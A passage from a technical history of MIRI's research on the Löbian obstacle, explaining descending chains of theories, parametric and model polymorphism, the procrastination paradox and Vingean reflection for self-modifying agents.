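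Logicians already had a chain like this. *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser, 1988) contrasts ascending hierarchies, which develop by continued reflection, with descending ones, which "rest on presumption". It defines an infinite sequence of consistent theories that extend PA, each of which proves the formalised ω-rule for the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) rebuilds the sequence with a condition much like Herreshoff's. In this version, the nth theory endorses its successor if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and otherwise contains only some basic arithmetic. Łełyk and Walsh note that Visser's theories, too, prove falsehoods of a simple kind.

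### A sound chain that endorses less

At the workshop of December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found an infinite chain whose theories prove only truths. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes it in two pages. Call the theories S_0, S_1, S_2, …. Each S_n consists of PA and a single extra axiom:

ψ(n) → S_{n+1} is consistent

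The condition is the same as Herreshoff's, with ZFC in place of ZF. Since PA can verify ψ(n) for any particular n, each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not that everything the next theory proves is true.

The consistency proof is carried out in ZFC. If ZFC is inconsistent, some smallest n codes a contradiction. For this n the condition ψ(n) fails, so the extra axiom of S_n is vacuous and S_n proves the same theorems as PA. S_{n−1} then amounts to PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, S_{n−2} adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to S_0. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S_0 is consistent. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if S_0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. An actual contradiction in S_0 would therefore allow ZFC to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh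 use the same argument for Visser's chain.

S_n is sound because its axioms are those of PA plus one extra axiom, which is true since S_{n+1} is consistent.

Proving that a theory is consistent is weaker than proving that all its theorems are true, but it is enough for Π1 statements. A statement is Π1 if it has the form "for every number l, …", where a computation can check what follows for any given l. If S_{n+1} proved a false Π1 statement, there would be a counterexample, which S_{n+1} could verify by calculation. S_{n+1} would then prove both the statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in S_n, which proves that S_{n+1} is consistent, so S_n also proves that every Π1 theorem of S_{n+1} is true.

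This also explains why these theories do not declare ZFC inconsistent. In Herreshoff's chain, each theory accepts the statement ¬C because the next one proves it. But ¬C means that a number with a certain property exists, so it is not a Π1 statement, and S_n has no axiom that lets it adopt ¬C from S_{n+1}.

The restriction's effect on an agent depends on the agent's goal. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time l, the AI does not destroy the world", which has to hold for every l. If a computer could in principle simulate the world, a finite calculation can check each instance, and the agents can approve one another indefinitely. The same is true for a goal with a deadline, such as lighting the lamp before noon, but not for a goal without one, such as lighting the lamp eventually.

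Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare expected utilities. In their model, an action earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each future time step, and later steps get smaller weights, which have a finite sum. An agent wants to prove that the weighted total for some action is at least the total for a default action. These totals are infinite sums, so no finite calculation can compare them directly. But the comparison holds exactly when, for every pair of times m and m′, what the action earns up to m plus the most it could earn after m is at least what the default earns up to m′. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable fractions, a finite calculation can check each instance, so the whole statement is Π1.

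The agents in this chain do lose some theorems, since S_n proves that S_{n+1} is consistent and S_{n+1} cannot. Fallenstein argues that they lose little by one common measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly the point up to which a theory can prove that the ordinals are well-ordered. The extra axiom of S_{n+1} is a Π1 statement, so S_n proves it and is at least as strong as S_{n+1}. The ordinals of successive theories therefore never increase. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, which is why the chains T+n failed, but here it means that the ordinals stay the same from some theory onwards. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

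### What logicians have proved about descending chains

Gödel's theorem rules out consistent theories that prove each other's consistency, as well as those that prove their own. Suppose that T proves T′ consistent and T′ proves T consistent. T can then prove that if T were inconsistent, T′ would prove that inconsistency. T′ would then be inconsistent itself, because it also proves T consistent. Since T proves that T′ is consistent, T proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh point out that the same holds for a circle of any number of theories, each proving the next consistent. Two agents therefore cannot avoid the Löbian obstacle by using different theories and trusting each other's.

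An infinite chain avoids this circularity. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list a chain of consistent theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could, even if all the theories must be sound. Smoryński's 1985 textbook records the result, so logicians already knew that chains like Fallenstein's existed.

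Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay also showed that PA cannot prove, for any such chain, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. In Fallenstein's chain, this is because PA would need the consistency of ZFC as an extra assumption to prove that the conditions ψ(n) always hold. Each agent in the line can approve the next, but the mathematics they all share cannot prove that this will continue.

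Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, asked what happens when each theory has to endorse the next for more than Π1 statements. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", as in "for every request there is a time at which it is answered". A Π3 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", as in "for every outbreak there is a time such that at every later time there are no cases". A theory is Π2-sound if all the Π2 statements it proves are true, and Π3-sound if all the Π3 statements it proves are true.

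They proved that a program can list an infinite chain of Π2-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Π2-sound, but that no program can list such a chain for Π3-soundness. For the impossibility proof, let D be the statement that such a chain exists for Π3-soundness. If D is true, there is a chain T_0, T_1, T_2, … of this kind. After T_0 is removed, it is still true that each remaining theory proves the next one Π3-sound. This is a Π2 statement, since it means that for every n there is a proof. A Π3-sound theory is consistent with every true Π2 statement, because otherwise it would prove the negation of a truth. So T_0 remains consistent when this statement is added as an axiom. Since T_0 also proves that T_1 is Π3-sound, the enlarged T_0 proves that the shortened chain is a chain of the required kind, and therefore proves D.

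Together, D and a little arithmetic imply their own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem D is false.

The argument does not apply to Fallenstein's chain, whose theories prove only that the next is consistent. A consistent theory need not be compatible with every true Π2 statement, so one cannot pass the description of the shortened chain on to the next theory. If PA proved that description, every theory in the chain would prove it too, and the argument would work. This is why Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's limit concerns what PA can prove.

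Herreshoff's theories endorse one another for all statements, including Π3 ones. They can form an infinite chain only because they are not Π3-sound; for example, they prove the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. So no better condition could have made the theories true while keeping the full endorsement. Fallenstein's theories are true but lack most of this endorsement. Pakhomov and Walsh's chain of Π2-sound theories lies in between. Agents using these theories could rely on one another for a goal such as answering every request, but each theory has the false axiom that a fragment of PA proves a falsehood. This axiom has no false Π2 consequences, so it does less harm than a false belief about ZF that leaves lamps unlit.

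Łełyk and Walsh examine chains that no program can list and find that some avoid the limit, depending on how the chain is encoded in arithmetic. These chains would not help an agent that has to compute which theory to install in its successor.

All the known chains also consist of artificial theories. Pakhomov and Walsh describe it as a well-known empirical fact that the theories mathematicians use are well-ordered by strength, and so contain no infinite descent. Descending chains generally need self-reference or some other special device. An agent that starts with PA or ZFC and wants an endless series of successors would have to switch to a theory that nobody would have chosen on mathematical grounds.

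### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's other workaround, gives every agent in the line the same theory. The idea goes back to a 2012 forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, which addresses Yudkowsky's question of how an AI could replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as it does. The post applies the idea to a game in which an opponent, Professor Quirrell, begins by showing the player a program's source code. The post's proof contained an error, and Fallenstein posted a new attempt with a reader's help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes a developed version of the idea.

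Programmers call a function parametrically polymorphic if the same code works for every type of data without knowing which type it has received. Here the unknown is a number. Add to the language of PA a constant κ (kappa), which names some natural number, and do not specify which. The theory T_κ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → (for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1))

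In words, if κ is positive and T_κ proves something about κ, then the same is true of κ − 1. When φ does not mention κ, the axiom reduces to the soundness schema of T_κ for its own proofs, on condition that κ is positive.

If T_κ could prove κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and so, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. But T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, because all its axioms hold when κ is 0. The new axioms are conditionals whose condition is false in that case, so they are true.

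The axioms also hold for every other value of κ, by induction. Suppose they are all true when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n, because the rules of proof preserve truth. So if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, n) is true. When κ is n + 1, n is κ − 1, so this is exactly what the new axiom requires, and all the axioms are true for n + 1 too. T_κ is therefore sound for every value of κ, although none of its axioms fixes that value.

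To make use of this, the agents need a goal that mentions κ. An agent that acts at time t performs an action only if it proves in T_κ that nothing bad will happen from t to t + κ. Suppose that it wants to build a successor that takes over at t + 1 and follows the same rule. It reasons as follows:

1. If κ is 0, only the present moment matters, and the agent can check for itself that building the successor does no immediate harm.
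2. If κ is positive, the successor will act only after proving in T_κ that nothing bad will happen from t + 1 to t + 1 + κ.
3. By the axiom, that conclusion is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. So nothing bad will happen from t + 1 to t + κ.
4. The agent can check the single step from t to t + 1, so nothing bad will happen from t to t + κ.

The agent loses one step of trust when it moves from κ to κ − 1, and gains one step because the successor starts later. The two cancel, and the successor can use the same argument to approve a successor of its own.

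Suppose that a time step is an hour and κ is 3. An agent that acts at 1:00 has to prove that all will be well until 4:00. Its successor takes over at 2:00 and will act only on a proof that all will be well until 5:00. The first agent may rely on this proof with 2 in place of 3, which covers the two hours from 2:00 to 4:00 that the first agent needs.

| Agent acts at | It proves safety until | Its parent may conclude safety until |
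|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 5:00 | 4:00 |
| 3:00 | 6:00 | 5:00 |
| 4:00 | 7:00 | 6:00 |

The agents' proofs leave κ unspecified and never use the number 3. Because T_κ is sound for every value of κ, the same proof at 1:00 also shows that all will be well for any number of hours. An outsider can therefore conclude that nothing bad will ever happen, but the agent cannot conclude this in T_κ, where it has only proved safety for κ hours and cannot even prove that κ is more than 0.

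### What parametric polymorphism costs

Unlike Herreshoff's theories, T_κ makes no false claims about ZF, but its axioms are strange things for an agent to believe. Nothing in the world corresponds to κ. An agent that wants the world to stay safe has no obvious reason to care about κ hours of safety, since for all it can prove, κ might be 0, in which case the future would not count at all. The designers know that the rule is a good one because T_κ is sound for every value of κ. If the agent accepted that reason as an axiom about its own theory, it would have the unconditional soundness schema, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

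Despite its new axioms, T_κ also proves no statement of plain arithmetic that PA does not already prove. Any model of PA, standard or not, becomes a model of T_κ if κ is interpreted as 0, because the new axioms then hold. For example, T_κ can prove that Goodstein's theorem holds if κ is positive, but it cannot prove the theorem outright.

Parametric polymorphism therefore meets only one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements for a satisfactory agent, indefinite tiling. The theory never becomes weaker than PA, however long the line of successors. But an agent that reasons in T_κ, like one that reasons in PA, does not generalise as Weaver's rational actor should. It also does not fully trust its own future reasoning. If it learns that it will prove some statement tomorrow, it can conclude today only that, if κ is positive, the statement holds with κ replaced by κ − 1.

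The lost step causes the most trouble when an agent relies on other reasoners, because the passage of time no longer makes up for it. Suppose again that κ is 3, and that at 1:00 the agent finds a reliable machine which reports that it has proved in T_κ that a certain action is safe until 4:00. The machine has erased the proof. The agent can rely on the result only with 2 in place of 3, which gives safety until 3:00, an hour less than it needs, so it would have to find the proof again. A successor that starts an hour later poses no such problem, even if it runs the same program as the machine.

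The clock example also shows that parametric polymorphism does not fully eliminate the weaker theories of the earlier chains. When κ is 0, T_κ amounts to PA. When κ is 1, its axioms imply that what it proves for κ = 0 is true, so it amounts to PA+1, and in general it amounts to PA+n when κ is n. If κ is 3, the agent at 1:00 reasons with the strength of PA+3, but it trusts its successor only as far as PA+2 would justify, and that agent's successor only as far as PA+1. All the agents use T_κ, so they are in the same position, but each still has a chain of weaker theories ahead of it, of unspecified length.

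Whether the agents keep their mathematical strength also depends on how parametric polymorphism is formalized. In another 2013 note, Fallenstein reported that their strength does decrease in one formalization, although giving all the agents the same theory was supposed to prevent this.

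## 2013 and 2014: the procrastination paradox and the danger of too much trust

The workarounds of 2013 were meant to give an agent as much trust in its successors as Löb's theorem allows. MIRI's researchers soon noticed that an agent with too much trust may put off a task forever, because at every moment it can prove that some later version of itself will do the task. Yudkowsky described this procrastination paradox in a short 2013 note. Fallenstein and Soares made it central to their 2014 paper, which treats the paradox and the Löbian obstacle as two aspects of one problem.

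### An agent with a fallback

In the 2013 draft, an agent had to prove that its action would lead to the goal or to a null outcome. The agents in the 2014 paper compare expected utilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and an action only has to be at least as good as a default. A fallback policy gives the default action for each observation. A second component, the suggester, looks for something better. It can be any program that returns either an error or an action together with a formal proof, in a theory T, of this target theorem:

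EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

Here o is the observation, a is the suggested action, f(o) is the fallback action, and EU is expected utility. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent performs a if the proof is valid and f(o) otherwise. The agent needs only a definition of EU that can be used in proofs in T, and never has to calculate EU.

Nobody has to trust the suggester, because as long as the theorems of T are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever the suggester proposes. Fallenstein and Soares relate this to Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The designers can choose "do nothing" as the fallback, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world, and rely on the suggester to find beneficial actions. The design guarantees only the second half of Goertzel's phrase, since an agent whose suggester never finds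 anything will do nothing forever.

In this model, an action includes the internal state it leaves the agent in. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action for the agent, as is leaving the code alone or moving an arm. The model adapts a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. The model has the naturalistic principle built in, which rules out the split criterion.

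### How the agent approves a successor

Suppose that action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design, which has its own fallback policy f′, its own suggester and a theory T′. The agent needs to prove two things about the world. One is that the utility of a is an average over what may happen next:

EU(o, a) = P(∗) · u + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, s(o′))

The sum runs over the successor's possible observations o′. P(o′) is the probability of each observation, s(o′) is the action the successor then takes, and EU′ is the expected utility from that point on. ∗ stands for the case in which the successor never gets to observe and act as designed, for example because someone has dismantled it, and u is the expected utility in that case.

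The agent must also prove that the successor's fallback policy is good enough, meaning that if the successor always took its fallback action f′(o′), the average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).

For example, let the old fallback action be worth 0.50. The successor breaks down with probability 0.1, which leaves a utility of 0.2. Otherwise it makes one of two observations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and its fallback actions are then worth 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.53, which is more than 0.50. The successor may find better actions, and the agent cannot predict them, but it only has to prove that the successor will not choose worse ones. It reasons as follows:

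1. The successor's code shows that, for every o′, the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
2. By the soundness schema for T′, an action with such a proof really is at least as good.
3. So for every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
4. The average is therefore at least what it would be if the successor always used its fallback, and so at least EU(o, f(o)).

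Line 4 is the target theorem for a. The designers would use the same argument to convince themselves that the original agent is safe, and Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use it too.

Line 2 requires T to prove the formalised ω-rule for T′. If the successor is to keep its parent's theory, T and T′ are the same, so T has to assert its own soundness. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write an extension of ZFC that does this, but by Löb's theorem the extension is inconsistent. It proves line 3 for every action the successor might take, without reference to the successor's code. It therefore proves that the successor's fallback policy is the worst possible policy, and a verifier using it would accept anything.

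### The button

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the trouble with an example that hardly depends on the details of first-order proofs, so an agent with some looser kind of self-trust may not escape it. In the example, an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves the same agent with the same code in the same situation.

The agent considers what will happen if it waits. At the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. It waits, and since every later step is like this one, it never presses the button.

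In the formal model, there is one observation and there are two actions. Pressing has utility 1 and is also the fallback. Waiting has the same utility as whatever the agent does next. If T asserts its own soundness, it proves each of these lines:

1. The agent's next action will be either to press, or to do something that T proves to be at least as good as pressing.
2. By the soundness schema, the next action will be at least as good as pressing, so its utility is at least 1.
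3. Waiting has the same utility as the next action, so its utility is also at least 1.

Line 3 is the target theorem for waiting. A suggester that finds this proof can present it at every step, and the verifier will always accept it. An outsider can see that nobody ever presses the button, so waiting forever achieves nothing.

Each agent relies on its successor's conclusion that the button will be pressed, so no agent ever presses it. A deadline would solve this. If noon is the last chance to press the button, the agent at noon has to do it, and the earlier agents are right to rely on that. This limits how much the example can show about real machines, which do not have infinite time. But the researchers wanted agents that could approve successors without limit, which requires reasoning that remains correct when there is no last agent.

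### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove line 2, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema. The proof in favour of waiting fails, so the agent presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest seeing the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox.

The paradox is very closely connected to Gödel's theorem. Let P be the statement that the agent presses the button. Because the agent is in the same situation at every step, a later version of it will press only if P is true. So the agent waits only if it finds a proof of P. But if it found one, it would wait, and a calculation in T would then prove ¬P, making T inconsistent. An agent with a consistent theory therefore always presses the button, and never finds a proof that it will. If the agent's search for proofs has no time limit, P is equivalent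 to its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel used in 1931.

### Consistent theories that procrastinate

A theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, so an agent that uses one can be expected to behave badly. Yudkowsky's 2013 note is about infinite chains of theories in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next. Herreshoff's chain is one of these, and its theories are consistent.

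Suppose agent n reasons in the theory T−n and presses the button unless T−n proves that some later agent will press it. T−n proves that agent n+1 either presses the button or has a proof in T−(n+1) that a still later agent will. T−n also proves that whatever T−(n+1) proves is true. So T−n proves that some agent after n will press the button, and agent n waits. The same holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button.

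These theories are consistent, but each proves a false statement about the button. In their nonstandard models, some agent presses the button, but only after every ordinary step.

The argument works for any such chain that a program can list, whatever conditions its axioms contain. If the theories were sound, an agent would wait only when a later agent was going to press, so some agent would eventually press. Since none does, the theories cannot be sound. Pakhomov and Walsh's limit on chains of Π3-sound theories also follows from the button example. "Some later agent will press" means that there is a later agent n such that, for every x, x does not code a proof that would make agent n wait. As Łełyk and Walsh explain, a theory is Π3-sound exactly when every statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y …" that it proves is true. Agents therefore need to trust only the Π3-soundness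 of one another's theories to procrastinate forever.

The result changes if every agent has to stop searching after a fixed time. A finite calculation can then settle whether a given agent presses, which makes "some later agent will press" a simpler kind of statement. Any statement of this kind that is proved by the theories in Pakhomov and Walsh's Π2-sound chain is true. Agents that use these theories may wait for a while, but eventually one runs out of time before it finds a reason to wait, and presses.

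Fallenstein and Soares write that the paradox also affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. MIRI's announcement of their work, *New paper* (2014), points to a technical report by Fallenstein on that case.

### Discounting the future

Fallenstein's chain of sound theories avoids the paradox, but its agents can rely on one another only for Π1 statements, and "somebody will press the button eventually" is not Π1.

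Fallenstein and Soares avoid this problem by discounting later time steps. Because the weights have a finite sum, the comparison with the fallback is a Π1 statement. In the button example, discounting helps because waiting lowers the agent's total utility. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent earns a utility of 1 at every step from the moment it presses. Pressing at once gives a total of 1, and pressing one step later gives 1/2.

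Pressing at once earns 3/4 in the first two steps, whereas waiting for one step earns nothing in that step and at most 1/2 afterwards. A consistent theory can verify these figures, so it cannot prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing at once. Each theory in Fallenstein's chain proves that the next is consistent, which is enough to rule out a successor that proves such a claim.

An agent that uses one theory in the chain can therefore approve a successor that uses the next, and so on without end. Fallenstein and Soares say that a version of their earlier proof shows this, but leave out the details for lack of space.

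However, discounting changes what the agent wants, so it can no longer be indifferent to when the button is pressed. With these weights, a future that goes well for twenty steps and then ends in disaster is worth more than 99.999 per cent as much as one that goes well forever. Weights that shrink more slowly would postpone the point at which disaster hardly matters, but such a point always exists because the weights have a finite sum. Discounting is acceptable for many tasks, but poorly suited to a goal such as preserving civilisation.

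### The Gödel machine's fallback

The paper's last part applies the model to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which it treats as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Such a machine faces the Löbian obstacle if it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory.

The choice of fallback causes a further difficulty, even for rewrites unrelated to proof checking. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a rewrite to be strictly better than keeping the present code, so the machine must prove an upper limit on what its present code will achieve. But it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the suggester might happen to use the contradiction to "prove" that the best possible policy is worth adopting, and the verifier would accept it. Because the machine cannot rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares conclude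 that it cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

This conclusion seems too strong for cases in which delay loses reward. Suppose a rewrite would earn the maximum reward at every step from now on, while the present code would earn nothing during the next step. No later luck could make up the difference, and the machine can prove this. The difficulty remains for rewrites that are good but not the best possible. An agent whose fallback is to do nothing avoids this difficulty, because it can estimate what doing nothing will achieve without considering its own theory.

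### Two requirements instead of one

The paradox changed what counted as a solution. Earlier attempts had to let an agent approve safe rewrites without limit. Now they also had to prevent it from delaying forever, and the existing workarounds differ in how they meet these two requirements:

| Theory the agents use | Can they approve successors without limit? | Does an agent press the button? |
|---|---|---|
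| ZFC for every agent | No | Yes, at once |
| T+7, T+6, … down to T | No | Yes, after a limited delay |
| Herreshoff's chain | Yes | No |
| Fallenstein's sound chain | Yes, for Π1 goals | Yes |
| T_κ (parametric polymorphism) | Yes, for goals that mention κ | Yes, at once |

In the descending chain, the agent that uses T+7 can prove that its successor's theory is sound, so it may leave pressing the button to the successor. The next few agents may do the same, but the chain is finite, so one of them has to press it.

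With parametric polymorphism, the goal has to mention κ, so an agent acts only on a proof that somebody will press the button within κ steps. All the axioms of T_κ hold when κ is 0, where "within κ steps" means now, so the agent can find such a proof only for pressing the button immediately. This prevents endless delay, but it also stops the agent from waiting when it would be sensible to, for instance when a successor with better information will certainly do the job tomorrow.

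## 2015: Vingean reflection and model polymorphism in a theorem prover

By the end of 2014, MIRI's researchers had several workarounds for agents that act on proofs, but all of them faced the objection that no real machine would act on proofs alone. They answered it by treating the Löbian obstacle as one case of the wider question of how an agent can reason reliably about a successor whose actions it can't predict because the successor is cleverer. They called such reasoning Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares discuss it in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, which MIRI's *New report* announced in January 2015.

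### Trusting a successor that one cannot predict

People already reason this way about some machines. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

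MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), explains why the researchers wanted a theory of such reasoning. People may never design a superintelligent machine directly. They may design a less capable one that improves itself or builds something better, and the result then depends on how well the first machine reasoned about the later ones. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing program verification methods could ensure that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. A general running a whole war needs the freedom to invent strategies nobody thought of beforehand, so verifying the general's behaviour is a different problem.

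In the usual model of rationality, an agent maximises expected utility by comparing the consequences of its actions, which include whatever its successor will do. A standard method for this is backward induction, which finds the best choice at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. To apply it to a successor, an agent has to work out the best choice in every situation the successor might face, which the Vingean principle rules out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the difficulty to Bayesian decision theory's assumption of logical omniscience, that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

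Formal proof fits the problem better because one proof can cover all of a successor's possible actions, like the proofs about "every b" in the 2013 model. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. According to the agenda, engineers often use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI might do the same before a dangerous self-modification, even if it otherwise reasoned more loosely.

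Soares and Fallenstein describe the earlier constructions as partial solutions in toy models and list two problems as open. The first is the Löbian obstacle, which they now express without reference to any particular theory, as the question of how an agent can avoid paradoxes of self-reference and still become highly confident in another agent that reasons the same way. The second is Vingean reflection in general, including for agents that are uncertain about mathematical facts. They concede that an agent that handled such uncertainty perfectly would also reason well about its successors, and so might need no separate theory for them. They wanted to study reasoning about successors anyway because so much depends on it.

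By the summer of 2015 the example problems looked more tractable. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, lists two workarounds for both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One is a chain of theories, like Fallenstein's, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. The other is model polymorphism, which developed out of parametric polymorphism. Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar were then implementing it in a theorem prover.

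### A logic inside itself

A theorem prover is a program that helps a user construct proofs and checks every step. Fallenstein thought people who studied only the mathematics of Vingean reflection might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar therefore set out to prove statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL).

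In higher-order logic, a statement can quantify over functions and sets as well as numbers, so one sentence can express the induction principle, which requires an infinite schema in PA. Every term has a type, such as the type of truth values, of numbers, or of functions from numbers to truth values. The logic assumes nothing about the basic type ind except that it has infinitely many members.

Fallenstein and Kumar use higher-order logic (HOL) in two roles. They reason in outer HOL about inner HOL, a description of the same logic that represents formulas and proofs as data structures. Gödel used the same method but represented formulas and proofs as numbers.

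Kumar and three colleagues had already proved in outer HOL that everything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. This is weaker than the self-endorsement that Gödel's theorem rules out, because it would hold trivially if inner HOL had no models. To get from "provable" to "true", outer HOL also needs the premise that a model exists. It cannot prove that premise without an extra assumption, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

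A model of inner HOL assigns a non-empty set to each type and a member of that set to each term. The set for a function type contains all functions from the input type's set to the output type's set. A model therefore requires a collection of sets closed under operations such as taking the power set (the set of all subsets of a given set). Fallenstein and Kumar obtain this collection by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

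A cardinal is the size of a set, and an infinite cardinal X is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- X is uncountable, which means larger than the set of natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than X, so is its power set.
- If one combines fewer than X sets, each smaller than X, the result is still smaller than X.

The size of the set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions, since a finite set has finitely many subsets and finitely many finite sets have a finite union. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is out of reach of smaller infinite sets, just as infinity is out of reach of finite numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because the cardinal would supply a model of ZFC and ZFC would then prove its own consistency.

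Suppose that outer HOL has a type μ whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a type has exactly as many members as it has subsets smaller than itself, so each member can stand for a different one of these subsets. Define "a belongs to x" to mean that a is in the subset that x stands for. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that, with this definition, the members of μ satisfy all the set-theoretic axioms needed for a model of inner HOL.

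A weaker assumption would have been enough for a model. They used this one because set theorists have studied it thoroughly, which makes it easier to be confident that they formalized it correctly.

### From "provable" to "true"

Given a model, the earlier theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in that model. But the terms of an inner statement refer to sets in μ, while those of the corresponding outer statement refer to ordinary numbers and functions, so Fallenstein and Kumar still had to show that the two statements have the same meaning.

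They define a function that represents each object of outer HOL by a member of μ, using different members for different objects of the same type. For any given term of outer HOL, their software proves that the term's inner copy, interpreted in the model, refers to the representative of the term's value. For "the successor of x", it proves this for x and for the successor function, then combines the results. It handles longer terms the same way, starting from their smallest parts. Most types and constants in HOL4, even the numbers, come from definitions, so the software must also repeat these definitions inside inner HOL and adjust the model for each one.

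Their example uses a predicate Safe t v, which at first has the trivial meaning "v is not t + 1". Let φ be the statement that Safe t 0 holds for every number t. The reflection principle for φ follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves the inner copy of φ.
2. By the earlier theorem, the copy is true in the model built from μ.
3. The copy's truth value in the model represents the truth value of φ.
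4. So φ is true.

The argument also works for false statements. The statement that Safe t 1 holds for every t is false, because 1 is 0 + 1. The reflection principle then implies that inner HOL has no proof of it. Outer HOL has thus proved that inner HOL is consistent, assuming that μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind.

Fallenstein and Kumar also prove in a single theorem that, for every v, if inner HOL proves that Safe t v holds for every t, then Safe t v does hold for every t. This is the formalised ω-rule, which the parent in the 2013 model could not use.

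The statement must not mention μ, because the model represents each type by a set smaller than μ, and such a set cannot contain all of μ.

### Why the assumption works only once

A parent that assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal can approve a successor that reasons in ordinary HOL. But that successor cannot approve its own successor in the same way, because the reflection principle covers only proofs from the ordinary axioms of HOL, and these do not imply that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

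One could try to include the assumption in the statement the successor proves, as in "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". Because this statement mentions μ, the software produces a theorem with the impossible condition that μ be smaller than itself. If the statement uses another type, ν (nu), the condition is that ν be smaller than μ, which is possible. The successor may then assume one inaccessible cardinal, but the parent must assume two, one larger than the other.

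The same step can be repeated any finite number of times. If the successor's proof assumes n inaccessible cardinals, the parent needs n + 1. By Gödel's theorem, the parent must always assume more than the successor, so the assumptions weaken as in the chain T+100, T+99, …, with each successor assuming one fewer cardinal.

### Trading a cardinal for an update

Model polymorphism allows this loss and makes something else shrink at the same rate. Fallenstein and Kumar explain it with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version.

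A simple safeguard would accept a new version only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement and its replacement mechanism is an exact copy of the old one. Verifying this system requires the reflection principle only once. However, the safeguard rules out any improvement to the mechanism, including its proof checker. A more general safeguard would accept any version that comes with a proof of its safety, whatever replacement mechanism it contains. Each version then needs to rely on the proofs that its successors will supply.

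Two definitions make this possible. LCA t is an assumption about μ that requires t nested inaccessible cardinals:

- LCA 0 means that μ is at least as large as ind.
- LCA (t + 1) means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset for which LCA t holds.

Safe t v now means that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v covers only the time before v replaces itself.

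The first system, v0, installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in HOL of this requirement:

for every t, LCA t → Safe t v

Fallenstein and Kumar prove a reflection principle for such proofs. If inner HOL proves the requirement for v, then outer HOL may conclude:

for every t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v

Outer HOL needs one more cardinal than inner HOL because of Gödel's theorem. If LCA (t + 1) holds, outer HOL can build a model of inner HOL in which LCA t holds. The proof about v covers every value of t, so Safe t v is true in this model. It is then also true outside, by the link between inner and outer statements. The construction may give a different model for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

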